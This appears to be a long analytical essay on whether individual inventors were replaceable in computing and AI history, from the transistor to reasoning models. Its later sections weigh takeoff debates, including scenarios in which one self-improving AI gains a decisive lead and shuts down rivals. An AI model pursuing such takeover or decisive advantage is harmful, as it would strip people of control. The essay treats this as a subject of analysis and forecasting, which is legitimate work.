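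Bell Labs was harder to replace than Bardeen and Brattain, who invented the transistor there. Without the two men, the world would have had a transistor about six months later, from Mataré and Welker in Paris, but it might have waited several years for one worth mass-producing if Bell Labs had not existed. The Paris device was good enough to amplify calls on the telephone line to Limoges, but Mataré and Welker disagreed about how it worked, and the French government was more interested in nuclear power. Bell Labs understood the physics better. Shockley used that understanding to design the junction transistor, which was much easier to manufacture, and in 1952 Bell Labs taught engineers from about 40 companies how to make transistors.

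The integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments tested his first on 12 September 1958, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote down his version on 23 January 1959. Kilby joined the parts with fine wires, while Noyce's design built the connections into the surface of the chip, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of the planar IC*. Nobody could have wired thousands of parts by hand, so modern chips descend from Noyce's version. The IEEE Computer Society's *Jack St. Clair Kilby* gives the usual view that Kilby built the first chip and Noyce made it practical.

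Noyce in turn relied on his colleague Jean Hoerni, who had worked out how to make transistors under a protective layer of oxide. Metal lines could run across that layer without touching the silicon beneath. In late 1958 Kurt Lehovec of a third company, Sprague Electric, found a way to stop neighbouring transistors on a chip from interfering with one another, according to Chip History's *1958*. Werner Jacobi had patented an integrated amplifier in Germany in 1949, and the British engineer Geoffrey Dummer had proposed a complete circuit in a single block in 1952. With so many people working on the problem, Kilby's absence would have delayed the chip by a few months. Hoerni's absence might have delayed it by a year or two, because the practical chip depended on his process and nobody else is known to have been as close to developing it.

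### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild and later a co-founder of Intel, used a graph with five points to predict that the number of components on the most economical chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that the law looks accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore himself changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. He expected the slowdown to arrive gradually, by 1980, once a new kind of memory chip had used up the gains from cleverer circuit design. But those memory chips failed commercially, and the slowdown came at once. Later writers settled on 18 months and often applied the law to a chip's performance instead of its number of components.

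By the 1990s the industry was using Moore's law as a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, put Moore in charge of its technology committee and in 1992 held a workshop in Texas for about 200 people. Spencer and Seidel describe in *International Technology Roadmaps* how 11 groups, each responsible for one part of chipmaking, worked out what they would have to achieve over the next 15 years. Nearly 300 people attended the 1994 meeting. Many experts doubted that the pace could last another 15 years, but nobody could agree on how it would slow, so the planners assumed it would continue.

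Chipmakers needed a shared timetable because they buy their machines and materials from many suppliers, and a change in one step affects the others. A company that makes light-sensitive coatings has to start work years before anyone builds the machine that will use them. The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Moore's law gave all these firms a target even when they could not see one another's plans. Executives felt bound by it because they believed their competitors were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a similar remark from Moore, who in 1996 called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

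The roadmaps also gave engineers early warning of obstacles. In the late 1990s they showed that a layer of insulation inside the transistor would be one molecule thick by 2005 and could not shrink further. According to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, groups of universities began looking for a replacement and passed their results to industry consortia. Leading companies had new transistors in their laboratories by 2003, and the technology was ready by 2007, after ten years of work. Kurzweil says the next method is usually ready when the old one reaches its limit, but in this case it was ready because people had seen the limit coming and organised hundreds of researchers to get past it.

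The timetable may even have changed the speed of the trend. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH, a research consortium that the American government and chipmakers set up together, set a goal in the 1990s of bringing out a new generation of chips every two years instead of every three, which the industry achieved. Adjusted for quality, the price of microprocessors fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm acknowledges that fiercer competition would have quickened the pace somewhat anyway. Some firms later called for a return to a slower cycle to protect their profits, but none dared to slow down alone.

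If each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area, 12 years bring four doublings at the slower pace and six at the faster one, which would leave the slower industry four years behind. Under the T·log₂(f) rule, losing an invention worth a factor of two causes a delay of one doubling time, or two years. A decision about the timetable can therefore matter more than most inventions, because it changes T.

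It is harder to say how much of this was due to Moore. Christophe Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps because Intel could keep to its schedule only if other companies supplied the right machines. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* asks whether he also created it. Someone else would surely have noticed that chips were improving exponentially. Joint planning would probably have come without him too, since Japan's government and chipmakers were already running shared research projects in the 1970s, and SEMATECH was a response to them. But another committee might have settled for a slower, three-year schedule.

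This history supports Randy Isaac's explanation of the smooth curve better than Kurzweil's comparison with a gas. It gives good reason to think that individual engineers were replaceable, since whole organisations existed to fill gaps, but much less reason to expect the curve to continue when the organising stops. According to SIA (2020), the association left the international roadmap after the 2013 edition, and the roadmap ended a few years later. The work has also become more concentrated. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so the company is essential for now, though no single engineer there may be.

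### From backpropagation to the transformer

Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means changing its weights until its answers improve. Backpropagation finds which changes help by starting from the error in the answer and working backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate in one pass how each weight affects the error. This takes only about as much computation as two or three runs of the network. Altering one weight at a time and running the network again would take a million runs for each small improvement to a network with a million weights.

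Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, as a way of tracking rounding errors. In his 1974 Harvard thesis, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train models. Few people noticed until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that networks trained this way learn useful features on their own. Yann LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States had each published versions in 1985. Backpropagation is therefore about as clear a case of multiple discovery as calculus. *Timing Technology*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that most successful start-ups had forerunners who tried the same thing too early. The first versions of backpropagation also came too early, because no computer in 1970 could have trained a network large enough to be useful.

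The method's great success came in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up, and within a couple of years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks. But Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland had already trained similar networks on graphics cards, and in 2011 theirs had beaten people at recognising traffic signs. If the Toronto team had not entered, another group would probably have won in the same way a year or two later.

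The contest may have been harder to replace than its winner. It used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li began to assemble in the late 2000s, when many colleagues thought better algorithms mattered more than larger datasets. ImageNet eventually held 14 million pictures, and other collections had far fewer categories. All the contestants depended on her work, so the fact that several teams did well in 2012 isn't evidence that she was replaceable.

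The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all language models. Earlier networks, called LSTMs, read a text one word at a time and stored what they had read in a limited memory. A transformer processes all the words of a passage together during training and lets each word draw directly on any other, a mechanism called attention. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to the older networks. A month before the transformer appeared, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also used attention and processed words in parallel, though it combined neighbouring words differently. Without the Google team, someone else would probably have dropped the other methods of combining words and kept attention within a few years.

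### Scaling and reasoning

Scaling is the practice of training larger networks on more text in the expectation that they will improve by a predictable amount. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found in 2017 that improvement followed predictable formulas. OpenAI studied these formulas in detail for language models, and in 2020 it bet on them with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Others also discovered the formulas, but it is harder to tell whether another company would have made the same bet, because the later models of similar size came from companies that had seen GPT-3 work. Without OpenAI, a delay of one to three years seems likely, since Google and Microsoft had the money and had been building larger models every year.

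OpenAI's 2020 formulas also wrongly implied that a company with ten times as much computing power should make its network about five times larger but use only about twice as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, found that both should grow about threefold. Many of the largest models built between 2020 and 2022 were too big for the amount of text they learned from. Leading researchers can slow a field as well as advance it, because other people follow their advice.

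OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. It works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards attempts that reach a correct result. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, so for 18 months its progress came from this kind of further training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method. DeepSeek had seen that o1 worked, but it had already described its reinforcement learning technique in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before o1 came out.

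Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests why several companies succeeded at about the same time. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and by then ordinary language models had become good enough to produce them. This is the pattern Ogburn and Thomas described.

The delays below are rough estimates of how much later each step would have come without the people who took it first.

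| Step | Who else was close | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Mataré and Welker | 6 months to 2 years |
| Integrated circuit | Kilby, Noyce and Lehovec, at three companies | 6 months to 2 years |
| Backpropagation | LeCun and Parker | Less than a year |
| Image recognition, 2012 | Cireșan's group | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformer | The Facebook team | 1 to 3 years |
| Scaling | Google and Microsoft | 1 to 3 years |
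| Reasoning models | DeepSeek | 6 months to a year |

Losing all these people would have set AI back by about 4 to 14 years if each delay had held up everything after it. The true figure might be lower, because some steps had to wait for something else anyway. Backpropagation, for example, had been well known for 26 years before the 2012 contest, and chips improved throughout that time. The figure might also be higher, because rivals learn from one another. Without the 2014 work on attention, both Google and Facebook would have lost their starting point.

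### Where AI's efficiency came from

Histories of this kind depend on judgements about which inventions mattered. Researchers have recently tried to measure a new method's importance by how much less computing it needs to reach the same result. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which adds up to a 22,000-fold improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, with halving times of six and seven and a half months.

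A rate that steady suggests a constant stream of small ideas from thousands of people. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computing the model then needed. Most of the improvements they tried on a small transformer saved less than half the computing. All of them together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

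Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
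| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72 per cent |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16 per cent |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12 per cent |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's share is ln 352/ln 3,360, or 0.72. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the remaining 2.6-fold gain is only about 9 per cent a year.

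These results weaken the argument from smooth curves to replaceable inventors. Suppose that the transformer's advantage f depends on the amount of computing C as

f = a·C^p

where a and p are constants. If C grows exponentially, so does f, even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which computing grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, which makes p about a third. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage and doesn't improve at all. A single invention, together with steadily rising budgets, can therefore produce a smooth exponential curve of "algorithmic progress".

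The exact shares are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, because the LSTM experiments stopped at a scale about 100,000 times smaller than the one that matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25 per cent. But engineers have spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the older design might do better if they worked on it as much.

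Their experiments also left out data, which may be the largest omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of model designs and public text collections from successive years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year. The comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han add that newer designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, an effect that experiments on small models can't measure.

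If much of the recent progress in AI came from filtering web pages and testing which mixtures of text work best, there is a strong case that the researchers behind it were replaceable. Many competent people can do that work, and software may soon do it by itself.

A third approach compares finished models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used in training. Over that period, the computing used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Companies had private advantages, but these mattered mostly for smaller models, where the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its computing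 as small developers did. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that money matters more than ideas. It can't measure the value of the transformer, because almost every model in it is a transformer. The method credits computing with gains that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, computing produces only because of the transformer.

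The studies give very different rates of progress, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public data and designs in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
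| Epoch AI | Best guess, including training after the main run | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year, while the amount of computing that the largest models use grows fivefold a year.

If the transformer provided a 352-fold gain, the T·log₂(f) rule gives an upper estimate of how long its absence would have delayed progress. Computing for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling about every six months, so making up for the missing gain would have taken a little over four years. This assumes nobody ever found the transformer or anything as good. The Facebook team was already close, so the actual delay would probably have been shorter. One idea can therefore provide most of the gain in AI without progress depending on the particular people who had it.

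### What a star researcher costs

Companies have recently paid individual researchers as if they were irreplaceable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025.

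Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new research group. Meta's previous models, Llama 4, had disappointed many users.

By late 2026, Meta's recruitment drive, the most expensive in the field's history, had produced new models but had not put the company in the lead. This is weak evidence about the recruits, because nobody knows what Meta would have built without them. It does show that hiring famous researchers isn't always enough to put a company with plenty of chips in first place, perhaps because the researchers had worked well in teams that stayed behind. Studies of inventors who lost a partner also suggest that researchers' work depends on the people they work with.

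A researcher can be highly paid and still easy to replace, because the salary reflects the size of the budget that their idea applies to. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a way to use it 1 per cent more efficiently is worth $500 million a year to the company. But if the field's efficiency doubles every eight months, the same gain brings AI forward by only about three and a half days.

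Competition pushes pay up further. When the winner takes most of the market, a company may pay enormous sums for someone who puts it a few weeks ahead, even though the technology would arrive at nearly the same time without them. Bell's telephone patent, for example, was worth a fortune despite Gray's rival filing. Some of the money also buys knowledge of a rival's methods, which have already been invented.

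Pay can also understate a person's importance. Linnainmaa was a student when he published his method, and Li was a young professor when she started ImageNet. Employers bid for people whose value they can already see, so they are likely to miss anyone working on a question that nobody else thinks important. Noam Shazeer was on Google's ordinary payroll in 2017, when he and seven others invented the transformer. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to bring him back.

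## The argument that one project or one insight could decide it

In most of the races behind modern computing and AI, somebody else was only a year or two behind the winner. If a short lead matters little in the long run, as with the transistor, the winner is replaceable. Some writers think machine intelligence will be different because a lead of months or even days could let one project decide the future for everybody else. Their argument has three premises.

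1. A few deep insights could make machines much more intelligent.
2. A machine that improves itself keeps increasing its lead over rivals.
3. Rivals cannot copy its improvements in time to catch up.

If all three are true, the project that comes first shapes the outcome. The argument does not need an irreplaceable inventor, because if the leading project had never existed, the runner-up would have got there slightly later. But the runner-up might have given its machine different goals, and nobody could have changed them afterwards. A small group could therefore decide what form a singularity takes but not whether it arrives, as on Vinge's view.

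### A lead of seven days

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. Some neutrons were released late, as fission products slowly broke down, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at that rate, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reaction, and one that can rewrite its own software resembles the fast one. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as on whether growth is above the threshold.

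Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that small changes in design can greatly increase intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving intelligence does not seem to have become steeply harder. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain architecture. This is reasonable evidence that a few changes were enough to turn a chimpanzee-like brain into a human one. But those changes took millions of years to evolve, and nobody knows how many equivalent changes today's AI still needs.

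He then describes two extreme outcomes. In a local explosion, a few projects work largely in secret, and their designs differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others. One project finds an algorithm that lets its AI sustain its own improvement. By the end, a seven-day lead amounts to a vast technological advantage, and the leading AI can shut down any competitor. In a global explosion, many similar AIs trade improvements, because the owner of an innovation earns more by selling it widely than by keeping it. Each AI then improves mainly through others' work, and those that fall behind can catch up cheaply.

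Sharing knowledge helps countries that are behind catch up. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, who could not acquire human genes.

Hyperbolic growth gives a formula for how a seven-day lead could become a large gap, though Yudkowsky does not offer one himself. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, A = C/(t* − t), with one seven days behind the other. When τ days remain before the leader's A becomes infinite, it is (τ + 7)/τ times the follower's.

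| Time left for the leader | Leader's level compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 7 days | 2 times |
| 1 day | 8 times |
| 1 hour | 169 times |

If growth were exponential, with a doubling every six months, the leader would stay 2.7 per cent ahead throughout. Real machines would hit physical limits before the infinite point, but by the time they did, the leader's advantage could be enormous. The table also implies that a close race gives little warning, since the two projects look evenly matched until the last few weeks.

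Yudkowsky leans towards a local explosion because he expects large returns from self-improvement. In his most extreme example, someone finds a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. But he admits that open-source chess programs moved him towards the opposite view, because they improved faster once programmers shared their algorithms. He also thinks the balance might be close enough for policy to decide, in which case a well-meaning project with enough money, computers and talent could take the lead. That project would most need the smartest researchers if better algorithms count for more than better hardware, or chips if hardware counts for more, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's comparison of language models suggests.

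No AI design has yet set off an intelligence explosion, but this is weaker evidence against a future one than it seems. Yudkowsky applies Laplace's rule of succession, by which an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After 98 designs without an explosion, the chance that the next one will cause one is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the next 99 will is 50 per cent. The rule is for people who know nothing else about the question, so any direct evidence about AI should outweigh it.

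### One researcher drawn at random

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an online essay that grew out of a workshop discussion, reduces the argument to its simplest form. It assumes that any AI that is created will come from the key insight of one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, and that humanity will survive if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously.

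The essay uses this model to work out what a donation to safety research is worth. Let A be the probability that somebody creates an AI, R the fraction of researchers whom a hundred good papers on safety would persuade, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then reduces the risk of extinction by

A·R/(100·C)

With A at 10 per cent, R at 30 per cent and C at $100,000, this is three in a billion. The essay puts the benefit at a little over two lives saved per dollar, but three in a billion multiplied by the seven billion people alive is 21. Its author found even the lower figure suspiciously large.

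In this model, no single researcher affects whether AI arrives, because if one drops out, another is drawn instead. But whoever is drawn decides whether everyone lives. In a field of 10,000, each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, and nobody can know beforehand who it will be.

Yudkowsky objected in the discussion below the essay that being careful does not make someone able to build a safe AI. A researcher who recognises the danger may only be able to stop, leaving the next researcher to decide whether to go ahead. If a fraction p of researchers would stop, an average of p/(1 − p) of them stop before somebody goes ahead. With p at 30 per cent, that is 0.43 researchers, or a delay of about ten months if a new insight comes every two years. With p at 90 per cent, the delay is 18 years. Persuading a minority therefore gains little time, and that time helps only if other people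 use it to make AI safe.

Another participant pointed out that careful projects are slower, so a reckless one is more likely to succeed first. If each reckless researcher is twice as likely as each careful one to come first, and 30 per cent of the field are careful, the chance that a careful researcher wins is only 18 per cent.

The model also assumes that one insight is enough. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes such an insight as one that would turn "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence, without gradual progress in between. No advance so far has done that. Even the transformer needed years of larger models and bigger budgets before it changed much outside research. If the last step also takes thousands of people and billions of dollars, an organisation will make the choices that matter, and the person with the insight may not control it.

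### Hanson's many small contributions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been Yudkowsky's main opponent on this question. They debated it in 2008 on a blog they shared, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book (MIRI, 2013). Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to happen across the whole world at once.

Hanson (2018), in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, argues that one project could jump far ahead only if AI progress is unusually lumpy, coming in a few large pieces. He holds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, though he accepts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, adds that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many kinds of abilities and powerful technologies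 that one project keeps secret for long.

A local explosion seems to need all three. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a reader of Hanson's essay noted that they may go together, because an AI that could improve itself would probably also make fast progress. If a very lumpy advance has a one in ten chance and each of the other two then follows half the time, the chance rises to one in 40. Hanson has good reason to think the combination unlikely, but we can't work out how unlikely from the description "each quite rare".

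In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero seemed to offer a test. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, because the program had surpassed human knowledge of Go without using any of it. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two big jumps in a row would be better evidence.

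AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can quickly overtake centuries of human learning in a narrow field. However, a large jump makes one project decisive only if its rivals cannot find out how it was done. DeepMind published its method and did not keep its lead for long. About seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook released an open-source program based on that method, which had won all 14 of its games against top professionals.

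Hanson proposed a test with more data. In most academic fields, citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research were much lumpier than other research, a few AI papers should get an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected no such difference but gave no figures for machine learning.

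Citations are a doubtful measure of progress because researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known. Hanson allows that citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case the curve would look the same however lumpy progress was. Citations are also very unevenly distributed on the common curve. If their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1, a typical value, the top tenth of papers get about 43 per cent of all citations. So even if AI is no lumpier than other fields, a small share of its papers may account for much of its progress.

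AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks badly wrong. His view that progress comes in small pieces has held up better, because many small improvements can add up quickly when thousands of people make them.

### How often technology jumps

Another way to measure lumpiness is to count how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of trend it put the technology. Suppose a machine's performance was 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

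According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions and examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Many of the trends were too irregular before the jump for it to mean much, and only ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead. Grace (2020) describes all ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

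| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
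| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had doubled in power twice, from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings that would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace, or 7,000 by AI Impacts' more detailed estimate. Grace suggests several reasons for the jump: physicists had only recently discovered fission, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion. But the American monopoly lasted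 only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies at Los Alamos.

Individuals clearly mattered to two of the other events. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable and kept raising money after the failures, and Grace thinks he may have brought the telegraph link forward by years. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It lost money for years, and about four decades passed before anybody built a larger ship. One person can therefore push a technology far ahead of its trend without changing the long-run trend.

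Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large and clear jump, but the group had chosen trends that looked likely to have one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies, judged that 12 had made big jumps, and estimated that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. At 8 to 32 per cent of technologies, large jumps are unusual but too common to rule out for AI.

Counting in years also has a drawback, because the size of a jump depends on how slow the earlier trend was. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of its trend because hardly anyone had built higher than the Great Pyramid in the previous four thousand years. AI Impacts did not count it among the ten clear cases. In a fast-moving field, a large advance may equal only a few years of earlier progress. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and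 then to about 15 per cent when the Toronto team won in 2012. That was roughly four years of progress in one, so AI Impacts recorded no jump of ten years. Yet a team three years behind would have no chance in the race that Yudkowsky describes.

### The Wright brothers' secret

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a different reason to doubt that one project will emerge without warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. On this view, a very powerful AI will already be transforming economies and armies before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

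Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this on Discord on 14 September 2021, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. Yudkowsky agreed that cruder versions always exist but denied that they need to have much effect. He argued that an hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a reaction, it was a reactor that almost could, and that chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas companies improve AI to make it useful. This is a good reason to expect useful AI before the most powerful kind, but it does not show how much earlier it will arrive.

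Both sides cite the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky's side cites them as evidence that a small team can know a "secret", something important that others could have discovered but have not. In December 1903 the brothers, who made bicycles in Ohio, flew an aeroplane that had cost them about $1,000. Nine days earlier, a machine that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had built with $50,000 of government money had fallen into the Potomac River. The Wrights had worked out how a pilot could control an aircraft in all directions, and had tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. In late 1905 they stopped flying for more than two years to protect their design while they looked for buyers. When Wilbur Wright flew in France in 1908, European pilots still could not control their aircraft nearly as well.

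Christiano thinks the secret lasted because the first aeroplanes could do almost nothing useful, so few people were trying to build them. He expects more people to work on a problem when the rewards are larger. The French aviator Louis Blériot flew across the Channel in 1909, and by the First World War many firms were making aeroplanes and the Wrights had lost their lead. The story supports both Yudkowsky's claim that a few people can be years ahead of everyone else and Christiano's claim that such a lead tends to disappear before the technology becomes important.

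AI is now a very crowded field, which favours Christiano's view. But his rule is hard to test, because whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After a surprise in AI, someone could likewise say that the field was crowded but the winning approach was not.

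Grace's account of transatlantic travel shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wrights' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range to cross until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as ships. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky's position that progress may look gradual afterwards, when people know what to measure, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Still, anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming.

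Events since the debate have mostly followed Christiano's pattern, but faster. Cruder AI systems came first and earned a great deal of money. In 2021 he guessed that a coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex might start at under $10 million a year in revenue and then double every year, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue from all its products was $17 billion in that quarter alone. This record does not refute Yudkowsky's main prediction, which is about what happens after an AI can sustain its own improvement.

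### Copying against compounding

Even gradual progress might give one party control. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defends this view with historical analogies. If AI made research 20 times as fast, a company six months ahead would have a lead equal to ten years of progress at the old pace. An army with weapons ten years more advanced than its enemy's has a large advantage, though not always a decisive one.

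Rivals can keep up only if they copy faster than the leader pulls away. Suppose the leader's level A grows hyperbolically, and the follower's level B grows by the same rule but also gains from copying:

dA/dt = kA²

dB/dt = kB² + c(A − B)

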